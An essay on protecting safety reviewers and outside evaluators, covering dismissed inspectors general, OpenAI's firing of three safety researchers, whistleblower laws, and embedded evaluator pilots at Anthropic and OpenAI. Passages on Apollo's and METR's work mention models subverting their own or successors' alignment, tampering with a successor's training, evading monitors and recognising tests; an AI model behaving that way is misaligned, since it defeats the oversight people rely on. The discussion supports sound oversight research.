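US inspectors general investigate waste, fraud and misconduct inside federal departments. The president can remove them, but the Inspector General Act requires him to give Congress 30 days' notice and a substantive, case-specific reason. On 24 January 2025, President Trump removed 17 of them without notice, citing only "changing priorities", according to the Washington Examiner's *Federal judge declines to reinstate eight inspectors general fired by Trump*. A two-sentence email informed them of their removal, and their departments then cut off their access to devices, networks and buildings, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*. CBS News reported that the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Judiciary Committee asked Trump for the missing notice and reasons, and that he had not replied by September.

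Eight of the inspectors general sued. On 24 September 2025, Judge Ana Reyes concluded that Trump had almost certainly broken the law, but she refused to reinstate them. Even if she had, he could have given Congress the required notice and lawfully removed them 30 days later. She called the missing notice "a statutory violation, not a structural breach", according to Government Executive (2025). She did not think that losing those 30 days was irreparable harm that justified reinstatement.

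Judge Reyes put off the question of back pay for the eight removed inspectors general until the Supreme Court had decided a related case. In June 2026 the Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president could remove a member of the Federal Trade Commission despite a law that required cause (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*). The ruling did not clearly settle the inspectors general's case, because their statute does not restrict the president's reasons for removing them and only requires him to wait and explain. In July 2026 Reyes set a timetable for the next stage. By then, 18 months after the removals, the eight had received no remedy, and the Senate had confirmed at least one replacement.

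Another federal employee, the prosecutor Maurene Comey, has done better in court. The Justice Department dismissed her by email in July 2025. She alleged that it did so because of her father, James Comey, a former FBI director and an opponent of Trump. Federal law allows the removal of prosecutors like her only for cause, with notice and a chance to respond (Furman, 2026, *Comey v. United States Department of Justice*). In October 2026 Judge Furman held that the dismissal was unlawful and granted her back pay, according to Law360's *Maurene Comey Illegally Fired, Entitled To Pay, Judge Holds*.

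The difference is partly due to the rights each law gave. A right to notice and reasons does little for a dismissed employee in court if the employer could have gone ahead anyway after giving them. A right to keep the job unless there is good cause for dismissal offers more protection, though Comey still waited 15 months for her ruling. An AI company could write either kind of rule into a contract, but the notice rule would seem to offer more protection than it gave the inspectors general.

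### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR's independent investigation. Jasmine Wang was a programme manager on the safety team. These details come from *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI told the newspaper that the three had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports the allegation that they had shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

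The three replied on 8 October with a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. They denied leaking concerns about the company's Astra model to The Information, a technology news site, and denied any misconduct in their dealings with METR. They wrote that such abrupt dismissals were "chilling the open culture OpenAI has prized in the past", and feared the company might use the dismissals to justify reducing outside auditors' access. They urged OpenAI to keep its advanced models open to monitoring and to honour its promise to let outside safety auditors work inside the company.

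Each of them also gave a separate account. Korbak said OpenAI had told him verbally, not in writing, that it dismissed him because of how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting, and its IT staff had not acted on her request to remove it. Balesni believed OpenAI had dismissed them for putting safety above the company's near-term interests. The letter described him as careful to remove sensitive details from material before he shared it.

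OpenAI publicly defended the dismissals on 9 October. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), it said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident.

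OpenAI's statements did not identify the information, the people who received it or the policies, so an outsider cannot tell who is right. The researchers have an obvious interest in saying they were punished for their principles, as OpenAI does in denying it. Both could be partly right, since the three researchers may have broken a rule that OpenAI would have enforced less strictly against people it found less troublesome. The best evidence on that would be how OpenAI has treated similar breaches by staff who do not work on safety, but it has not published this information.

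### When the reasons for a dismissal are secret

Even if OpenAI's decision was justified, it could discourage other reviewers, because they can judge it only by what they see. Suppose a colleague thinks there is a 20% chance that a company punishes dissent. Suppose also that, in a given year, a company that punishes dissent has a 30% chance of dismissing safety staff without explanation, and a company that doesn't has a 10% chance. After one such dismissal, the colleague should raise the estimate to 43%.

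This affects the colleague's decisions even though no manager has said anything to them. Suppose that losing the job would cost the colleague 50 units, and that a company that punishes dissent would certainly dismiss them for refusing. The expected cost of a refusal (C in the earlier rule) then rises from 10 to about 21. If a bad approval would come to light half the time and cost the colleague 100, as in the earlier example, they now refuse only when the chance that the action is bad exceeds 43%, up from 20%.

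Vague reasons also leave employees whose work includes talking to outside evaluators unsure which messages broke the rules. These employees will probably hold back messages, including many that the company would have been happy with.

A company must still be able to enforce confidentiality. Reviewers see security flaws, customers' data and unreleased models, and a careless or malicious leak could help an attacker. If a company could never dismiss a reviewer for leaking, it would have a good reason to show reviewers less, and they would then judge risks badly. The same article of the GDPR that protects data protection officers also binds them to secrecy. A company may also have fair reasons not to publish its evidence for a dismissal, such as protecting the privacy of the person dismissed or not repeating the leak.

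Someone outside the company's management could examine the evidence in confidence and publish only the conclusion. In the example above, suppose a company that punishes dissent could dismiss safety staff and get a favourable finding only 2% of the time, while a company that doesn't punish dissent could still do so 10% of the time. A dismissal upheld by the outsider would then lower the colleague's estimate that the company punishes dissent to about 5%. An honest company would therefore benefit considerably from this check.

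### Which AI reviewers the law now covers

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It protects employees of companies that train the largest models only if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. The attorney general has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, in *The People of the State of California v. OpenAI Foundation*, so the office is evidently willing to act on such matters.

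The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a risk that one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. If the employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. This rule is strong because it puts the burden of proof on the side that has the records. But an outside evaluator such as METR is not on the list of recipients, so talking to one is not in itself protected.

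The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive covers many more people, including contractors, job applicants and former staff. Since August 2026 it has applied to reports of breaches of the AI Act. It treats a poor appraisal or the loss of an expected contract renewal as possible retaliation. Once a person shows that they made a report and then suffered harm, the employer must justify its conduct. The main gap is that the AI Act's duties on human oversight do not apply yet, so a benefits clerk whose manager forbids overrides cannot yet report a breach of them. The clerk might still be able to report a breach of the GDPR.

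| Reviewer | SB 53 | EU whistleblower rules |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk or clinician whose employer uses AI | Not covered | Covered when reporting a breach of a duty already in force |
| Agent monitor at a frontier AI company | Covered if the job includes managing the risk of critical incidents | Covered when reporting a breach |
| Employee on a release committee | Covered on the same condition | Covered when reporting a breach |
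| Outside evaluator | Not covered, because the developer does not employ them | Covered when reporting a breach found through their work |

The European column mainly helps people who work in Europe. An engineer in San Francisco would probably struggle to rely on it.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act is still pending in the US Congress. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it with colleagues from both parties in May 2025. It would protect employees and contractors nationwide, and would cover reports that a company had failed to respond to a substantial and specific danger, even if no law had been broken. Remedies would include reinstatement and double back pay.

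### Reporting wrongdoing and refusing as part of the job

All of these laws protect people who report something, but most reviewers' refusals are not reports of wrongdoing. A release reviewer who asks for two more weeks of testing may only think the evidence is too thin, without suspecting a violation or foreseeing a catastrophe. If the company then dismissed that reviewer, they would have a weak claim under SB 53. The claim would be much stronger if they had written to a manager that the release posed a specific danger of mass casualties, so a reviewer who wants protection has some reason to exaggerate the danger.

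This gap is starker in US constitutional law. Richard Ceballos, a prosecutor in Los Angeles, wrote a memo recommending that his office drop a case because he believed a sworn police statement contained serious misrepresentations. He said his superiors then retaliated against him. In *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006), the Supreme Court held 5–4 that the First Amendment did not protect the memo because he had written it as part of his official duties. This rule gives the least protection to employees whose job is to raise objections. Other laws protect some of them, and SB 53 is unusual because it was written for staff whose ordinary work is managing risk.

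Article 38(3) of the GDPR fits reviewers better, because it protects data protection officers for performing their tasks. They do not have to show that anyone broke the law or that their advice was correct. An AI reviewer would need the same protection for mistaken refusals made in good faith. Otherwise reviewers could safely refuse only when they were certain of being right, which would usually be too late. The employer would still need a way to remove a reviewer with consistently poor judgement, but it should have to rely on a record of many decisions rather than a single decision it disliked.

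### Terms, boards, appeals and severance

A fixed term protects a reviewer without anyone having to prove the motive for a dismissal. EU institutions appoint their data protection officers for three to five years. They can dismiss an officer early only if that person no longer meets the conditions for the job and the European Data Protection Supervisor, an outside authority, consents. The consent requirement makes this protection considerably stronger than what the GDPR gives officers elsewhere.

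Short terms can weaken this protection. Members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group serve one-year terms, so leadership can decline to renew an awkward member instead of dismissing them. Longer renewable terms also have a problem, because a reviewer who hopes for a second term has a reason to be agreeable towards the end of the first. A single long term avoids this, but the reviewer will need another job when it ends. A guaranteed post of similar rank, or a year of protection like Germany's, would help.

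A company can also allow only its board to dismiss a reviewer, and require written reasons. A manager whose launch the reviewer has delayed then cannot fire the reviewer alone, and the company has to commit to one explanation at the time. A reason that a manager gives only verbally, as Korbak described, is easy to change later. But directors usually hear the managers' side first, and a board cannot consider the dismissal of every benefits clerk, so this protection suits a few senior reviewers. The inspectors general had a right to have their removals explained, but it did not help them because the president ignored it without consequence. A contract could address this by letting a dismissal take effect only once the reviewer has the reasons in writing.

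An outside appeal tests whether those reasons are true. It has to be quick, because a reviewer who wins after 15 months may not get the job back, and the company will have released the model long before. A company worried about leaks could immediately suspend the reviewer's access to its systems but keep paying their salary while a panel bound to secrecy spends a month examining the evidence. One month's salary is a small cost for a company that is confident in its case. The company should not choose the panel alone.

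Severance pay makes dismissal less harmful to a reviewer without anyone having to decide who was right, but not if the reviewer must agree to stay silent to receive it. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. OpenAI apologised, released former employees from the agreements and said it would not take back anyone's vested shares. A company can reasonably make severance conditional on keeping trade secrets, which employees have a duty to do anyway, but it should not require silence about how it treats its reviewers.

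In the earlier example, severance worth 30 of the 50 units that the reviewer would lose reduces the expected loss for refusing from 21 to about 9, which more than cancels the effect of the unexplained dismissal. But severance doesn't keep the reviewer in the job. A company with billions at stake can afford to pay a year's salary to each person who refuses and appoint someone more agreeable instead. Only a rule that keeps the reviewer in place, such as requiring outside consent before a dismissal takes effect, prevents this.

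## Outside evaluators working inside AI companies

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began to admit embedded evaluators, who work for an outside organisation but assess the company's safety from inside it, with access to its internal systems. The company can stop admitting these evaluators, but it cannot dismiss them from their jobs, and its managers do not appraise them or set their salaries. Their independence depends mostly on who funds their organisation and on the terms of their access.

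Until recently, outside testers usually received a nearly finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive their developers, explains why this is too late in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Some of the worst risks arise while a company uses a model internally. For example, a misaligned model might tamper with its successor's training. Other risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model, and testers cannot see these procedures if they have access only to the model. Models may also recognise that they are being tested. The Hugging Face incident happened during development, so a test of the final model could not have caught it. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it wants to do the work, but the argument is good.

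### Bank examiners as a model

When Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed embedded evaluators in September 2026, he cited the supervisors who work inside banks. In the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency keeps examiners at the largest national banks full time. They have a legal right to see the bank's records and question its staff, and the bank cannot choose or dismiss them. If they find a serious enough problem, the agency can order the bank to stop a practice and remove its executives.

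Banks pay for this supervision through fees that depend mainly on their size. The agency therefore doesn't lose a client when an examiner is strict, unless the bank changes regulator. In 2007, the mortgage lender Countrywide switched to an agency with a reputation for leniency.

Supervisors who work inside a bank risk being captured by it. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to examine why its supervisors had missed so much before the financial crisis. Beim found that they deferred to the banks and were reluctant to speak up. One person told him they had seen capture set in within three weeks on the job. These supervisors were public employees whom no bank could fire, so daily contact and a need for the bank's cooperation may be enough to make a reviewer less critical. The findings rest on a small number of interviews,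 but they apply to any evaluator who works inside the company being evaluated.

### The pledges of September 2026

Amodei committed Anthropic to giving embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", in a passage that *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes in order to attack. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess training as well as finished models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar pledge on 12 September. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Elon Musk agreed with Amodei, and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was right but the details still needed work.

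Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies promised to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. That promise is easier to keep than a promise to give evaluators employee-like access. When OpenAI announced its own programme in November, it cited the accord but not Altman's pledge. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks this looks like a retreat from the stronger commitment (Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*).

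An important difference from banking is that a bank examiner's powers come from a government, while an embedded evaluator has only the rights the company has agreed to.

### METR at Anthropic

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, the non-profit that investigated the Hugging Face incident. The team's six members received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team (春夏冬, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, 2026). For an earlier review of a February 2026 risk report, METR worked from a less redacted copy of the report, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions (METR, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated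 R&D" section*).

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) says that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions but can require redactions.

Two METR reports published on 5 November show how much the right to redact matters. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help its competitors move faster. METR had the right to disclose that material had been redacted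 and whether its findings depended on that material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

In the other report, METR reviewed part of Anthropic's August risk report and could compare the private version with the public one. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low. But in its *Review of the "Risks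 from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

An outsider without the private report could not have made this correction, and an employee would have found it hard to publish. The correction is good evidence that deep access can lead to public criticism, but it involves only one evaluator and one company, and the criticism was fairly mild.

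Readers still have to trust METR's judgement for much of the rest. Ajeya Cotra, an AI risk researcher writing in a personal capacity, explains why this is a problem in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She thinks that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI safety is premature, because researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. A financial auditor's one-page opinion is useful because accountants broadly agree on how to reach it. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and other experts can't offer their own without seeing it. Anthropic's reason for the redactions may still be sound, since publishing what speeds up its AI research could speed up everyone else's research too.

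### Four pilots at OpenAI

OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It has four evaluators, each with a separate task.

Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months to look for subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine its own or its successors' alignment or controls. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the team will study whether training encourages subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI uses models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo plans to publish two reports.

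METR will search for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. OpenAI selected the run, but METR sets its own priorities within it. The two organisations have provisionally agreed on another assessment of OpenAI's monitoring.

Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has six weeks from early December to examine OpenAI's internal alignment tests. It will see a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, along with their written reasoning and many transcripts of earlier runs.

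Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some. Mowshowitz writes that this looks a lot like contract work. It may make the models safer, but it is closer to consulting than to independent review.

The most detailed published terms are in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and they are useful to compare with METR's position at Anthropic.

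| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing, under Amodei's pledge | Six weeks, with a fuller assessment intended for early 2027 |
| Who pays | METR takes no cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models | Transluce takes no payment; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace |
| Who sets the questions | The pledge covers safety practices, incidents and training | The agreement covers OpenAI's alignment tests, and OpenAI decides on requests for more access |
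| Who can end it | Anthropic, because no law obliges it to continue | It expires by itself, and a follow-up needs OpenAI's agreement |
| Who controls publication | METR writes the conclusions; Anthropic can redact non-public information | Transluce writes the report; OpenAI can request redactions and bars results on internal-only models |
| Can the evaluator stop anything? | No | No, but it can go to a board committee that can halt a release |

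OpenAI also reviews and approves the individual Transluce staff members, and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. A company has to check who will see its secrets, but the same power would let OpenAI reject someone with a reputation for being difficult. A fair rule would require it to give Transluce its reason. Transluce is partly protected if OpenAI limits its access, because it will report what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions.

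Disagreements go first to a contact person at OpenAI, then to executives and the foundation's Safety and Security Committee. Transluce can raise concerns with the committee directly. OpenAI's protocols for the pilots also include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

OpenAI may ask Apollo, one of its outside evaluators, to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it may not request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so. Employees may be mistaken, so some check is reasonable, but this one lets OpenAI decide whether to confirm an embarrassing account.

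The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a greater loss, because the main reason to embed evaluators is to find problems before a company releases a model. Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee. The public will have to rely on the committee to act on anything alarming.

One of the seven principles OpenAI set out in September is that it should also get time to fix problems before evaluators publish them (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Security researchers routinely give companies this time so that attackers cannot exploit a flaw first. This reason for delay is weaker when evaluators find poor management, because the delay then mostly protects the company's reputation.

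### The AI Evaluator Forum's five conditions

Two months before the pilots, more than 100 people, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, signed AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Several signatories work for evaluators, among them Transluce's chief executive and a member of METR's policy staff. The letter therefore partly lists what evaluators want for themselves, but it is still the most useful standard available for judging these arrangements.

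The letter asks that evaluators be independent, meaning that AI companies do not own or govern them or have other significant business with them, and that no payment depends on their findings. METR and Transluce seem to meet this condition. Accenture, a consultancy that Anthropic also uses as an evaluator, probably does not, because the two companies announced a partnership in December 2025 to bring Claude to business customers. Goodfire's independence is also doubtful. Anthropic invested in it in 2025, and The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying it for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the offer down.

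The letter also calls for companies to embed several organisations with different expertise, and to let them disclose where they disagree with each other and with the company. OpenAI does well on the number of organisations, with four. Anthropic works with METR, Accenture and SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks. METR published a disagreement with Anthropic in its November review.

Both companies fall short of the letter's demands on transparency. The signatories would allow redactions only for a limited time and only to protect certain critical interests, such as intellectual property, privacy and public safety. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's November reports, and OpenAI's agreement with Transluce also covers non-public information in general. Transluce comes closer to the unfiltered contact with the board that the letter demands, since it can go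 directly to the Safety and Security Committee.

Protection against retaliation is harder to judge. The letter mentions hostile lawsuits, and funding that would continue after unflattering findings. METR says it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so losing access to one company would not bankrupt it. But a company can punish an evaluator without suing, by declining to renew the arrangement. Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk, and those employees will have noticed that OpenAI dismissed METR's technical contact, whatever the reason.

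The last condition is that evaluators have as much access as the company's own highly privileged employees who do comparable work. Anthropic appears to come close to this. OpenAI does not, and Transluce says its own access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the outside evaluators at OpenAI have very narrow scopes, that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo has said the terms do not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. Its head of research,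 Alex Meinke, said OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also said that evaluators can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list. OpenAI gave this access voluntarily, and starting small is sensible for a company sharing its most sensitive material with outsiders. But under these limits, an evaluator confined to one part of another training run, with no access to staff messages, would probably not have learned of the warning signs of the Hugging Face incident, which an internal team noticed in May.

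The AI Evaluator Forum also has a standard, AEF-1, which sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. METR, SecureBio and Transluce have begun to use it. Transluce will use AEF-1 to document the conditions of its OpenAI pilot in its final report, so readers can compare them with the conditions other evaluators document in the same way. AEF-1 cannot make OpenAI grant more access, but evaluators who have to record each missing condition will find it harder to make a restricted assessment sound thorough.

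### Friends, funders and a shared movement

Gyges answers the question in his title with a flat no. His most serious objection concerns METR's social connections to AI companies. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of these companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

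Gyges also objects to METR's finances. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models for research, which can be worth a great deal. Its recent funding included $10 million from a RAND Corporation programme whose money came from Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work. Coefficient's main donors are investors in Anthropic, and its former chief executive now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. Gyges suspects the money was always meant for METR but admits he cannot prove it. The funding does connect METR to Anthropic, but indirectly, and the connection is much weaker than the one between a Gujarat auditor and the factory that hired and paid them.

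His complaint about staff numbers is less convincing. METR has about 35 employees and Anthropic has thousands, but bank examiners are also vastly outnumbered at a large bank. They manage because the bank has a legal duty to keep records and answer truthfully. METR's real weakness is that it has no such law to rely on, so it cannot cover everything or compel answers to the questions it does ask.

Many people at evaluation organisations, AI companies and the foundations that fund AI safety also come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long treated advanced AI as a danger. An essay on the movement's forum, *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, argues that safety groups that depend on wealth from Anthropic shares become less able to say that Anthropic should be constrained, even if Anthropic is behaving well. People who fear AI may judge AI companies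 harshly, but the likelier danger is that they trust a company whose staff share their fears.

METR disclosed these ties itself, which speaks well of its honesty, but the experiments on disclosure suggested that disclosing a bias does not remove it.

Several evaluators catch more problems than one, provided that they don't all make the same mistakes. Suppose three evaluators each have a 40% chance of missing a serious problem. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss it 6.4% of the time. But suppose all three share a blind spot that covers 20% of problems, and each independently misses 25% of the rest. Each still misses 40% overall, but all three now miss the same problem about 21% of the time. A fourth evaluator with the same blind spot would barely lower that figure, while one from a different background might lower it a lot.

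The hardest objection to answer is that few people without ties to AI companies can do the work. An accounting firm's staff would have fewer friends at Anthropic, but they could not search a training run for signs of deception. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, has stressed that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. An evaluation organisation could treat specialists with ties to the company as expert witnesses, and leave the final judgement to people from fields such as aviation safety or bank supervision who have no friends there.

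### A stop authority outside the company

Even an evaluator with perfect access and no personal ties to the company could only warn or publish. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose an outside supervisor with the authority to stop a system, established in three steps. The first step, and the only one they ask for now, is for a company to publish who holds which powers, which it can do alone and without slowing down. A contract would then give an outsider the power to stop the system, and a law would eventually make the arrangement binding.

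They also set a test for any company that says it has such controls. The company should name the person who decides, give the date the arrangement took effect, provide a number that someone else can measure, and point to a stop that somebody has used or tested under independent observation. If nobody has used or tested one in this way, the company should say so. Anthropic and OpenAI can give dates and numbers for their embedded evaluators but cannot point to an outside stop.

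A contract of this kind would need money that the company under review cannot withhold. AI companies could pay into a pooled fund according to a fixed formula, as banks pay their supervisors, and someone independent of the companies could use the fund to hire evaluators. The Gujarat researchers paid their auditors from a central pool for the same reason. Evaluators would still depend on the industry as a whole, so the companies should not be able to reduce the fund by acting together.

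The contract would also need a written procedure for handling disagreements, with deadlines. For example, the company's head of safety might have two days to answer an objection and the chief executive another three. If neither resolved it, training would pause on the sixth day until the outside supervisor decided. At OpenAI, Transluce can already take disagreements to the foundation's committee, but the terms Transluce describes don't require work to stop while the committee considers an objection.

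### What happened at Credit Suisse

The failure of Credit Suisse, then Switzerland's second-largest bank, is a warning that a supervisor may have the power to stop a company and not use it. FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, carried out 108 on-site reviews at the bank between 2018 and 2022. It recorded 382 points that needed action and rated the risks in 113 of them as high or critical, according to its December 2023 report. FINMA could order changes, bar individuals from senior posts, withdraw the bank's licence or force it through a restructuring, but it could not impose fines.

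The bank's scandals and losses continued, and customers withdrew enormous sums in late 2022. By March 2023 the authorities had prepared a restructuring that would have wiped out the shareholders and turned some of the bank's debt into new capital. Instead they arranged a takeover by UBS, its larger rival, for 3 billion francs, partly because they feared that a restructuring would unsettle markets worldwide.

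The takeover may have been the right choice that weekend. FINMA argued afterwards that it had needed more powers, including the power to impose fines and hold individual managers responsible. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry mainly blamed the bank's own leaders, but it also criticised FINMA for easing the bank's capital requirements in 2017. Years of well-documented warnings didn't make the bank change enough, and the strongest power was so destructive that the authorities preferred not to use it.

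A supervisor of AI companies could easily end up in the same position. Suppose a serious accident would do 200 units of harm and a stop would prevent it. If the only stop available is to shut down the company's models, which would do 100 units of harm, a supervisor who weighs the two will act only when the chance of an accident exceeds 50%. If the supervisor can also pause one training run for two weeks, which would do 4 units of harm, a pause makes sense when the chance exceeds 2%. An outside supervisor therefore needs small stops far more often than large ones.

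Agreeing on triggers in advance would also help, because the supervisor would not have to find the courage to act when the time came. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of stock exchanges, which halt trading when prices move by an amount fixed beforehand. FINMA had no such trigger for its last resort and had to decide over a weekend, during a panic.

### What the US bills would add

Publicity gives evaluators some influence even when no law forbids companies to deploy dangerous systems. METR's November report on Anthropic, for example, led to calls for new regulation, according to NPR. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, a forum essay, therefore goes too far when it argues that evaluators' work makes sense only with such a law. But a company willing to accept bad publicity can ignore an evaluator, and only a law would change that.

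By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals, which the news site Transformer compared in *The strongest AI bills yet*. None is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards.

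The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, comes closest to bank supervision because it would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, which is a long time given that a pilot already covers OpenAI's largest training run.

A company could not end a government evaluator's access or approve the evaluator's findings before publication. But the government could pressure the evaluator, since it may want a national champion to win a race or may be a large customer of the company. Public employees can also lose their jobs without the legally required notice, as the removal of the inspectors general showed. The government would have to compete for staff with AI companies that pay far more, and some evaluators might see the job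 as a route to one of those companies. Congress could reduce these risks by giving evaluators fixed terms and cooling-off periods, and by keeping private evaluators such as METR inside the companies alongside them.

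## Checking whether reviewers use their independence

Fixed terms and outside funding make it safer for reviewers to refuse requests, but a well-protected reviewer may still approve everything. Counting refusals is a poor way to check for this. A low count, like the low rejection rates of ethics boards, may mean that the requests were good, that the reviewer was timid, or that the reviewer got people to change dangerous requests before submitting them.

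A high count of refusals is not much better evidence of independence. A reviewer who fears blame may refuse dozens of harmless requests and still approve the one the chief executive wants. Reviewers given a target for refusals could meet it by refusing requests nobody cared about. To judge a reviewer's decisions, a checker must already know the right answer in some cases.

### The fictitious medical device

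The GAO sent a case of this kind to three commercial ethics boards in an undercover test that ended in March 2009. Its investigators invented a medical device company, whose only premises were a mailbox, and a device to help women heal after surgery. The device resembled several of the FDA's examples of significant-risk devices. The investigators wrote the study plan using material from the internet and forged the lead researcher's CV and medical licence.

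Kutz (2009) told Congress in *Human Subjects Research* that one board approved the study unanimously. The board's minutes described the device as "probably very safe". The investigators had claimed that the FDA had already cleared the device, but the board did not check the agency's public database, which had no record of it. The board also did not ask for the results of the animal tests mentioned in the plan. It mainly wanted a consent form that someone with a fifth-grade reading level could understand.

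The second board asked for the animal results, and an employee later called the plan "junk". A member of the third said it was the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board". Both boards sent so many questions that the investigators gave up.

The investigators also registered a fake ethics board with the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) and advertised its "Fast Approval!" A real company sent the board a study involving invasive surgery. HHS then approved the invented company's application to use the board as its reviewer, which allowed the company to apply for federal research money. Three HHS employees handled about 300 board registrations and 300 applications of this kind from researchers every month, without checking whether the information was true.

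The board that approved the device was Coast IRB, of Colorado Springs. *IRB Caught in GAO Sting is Closing its Doors* (Koustas, 2009) reports that Coast agreed in April 2009 to stop reviewing new FDA-regulated studies and to halt enrolment in existing ones, and soon announced that it was closing. According to the trade magazine Applied Clinical Trials, Coast protested that the investigators had committed mail and wire fraud and forged a state medical licence.

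Coast had a point about the forgeries, since none of the three boards questioned the CV or the licence. But the other two found plenty wrong with the study, even though they didn't notice that the researcher was fictitious.

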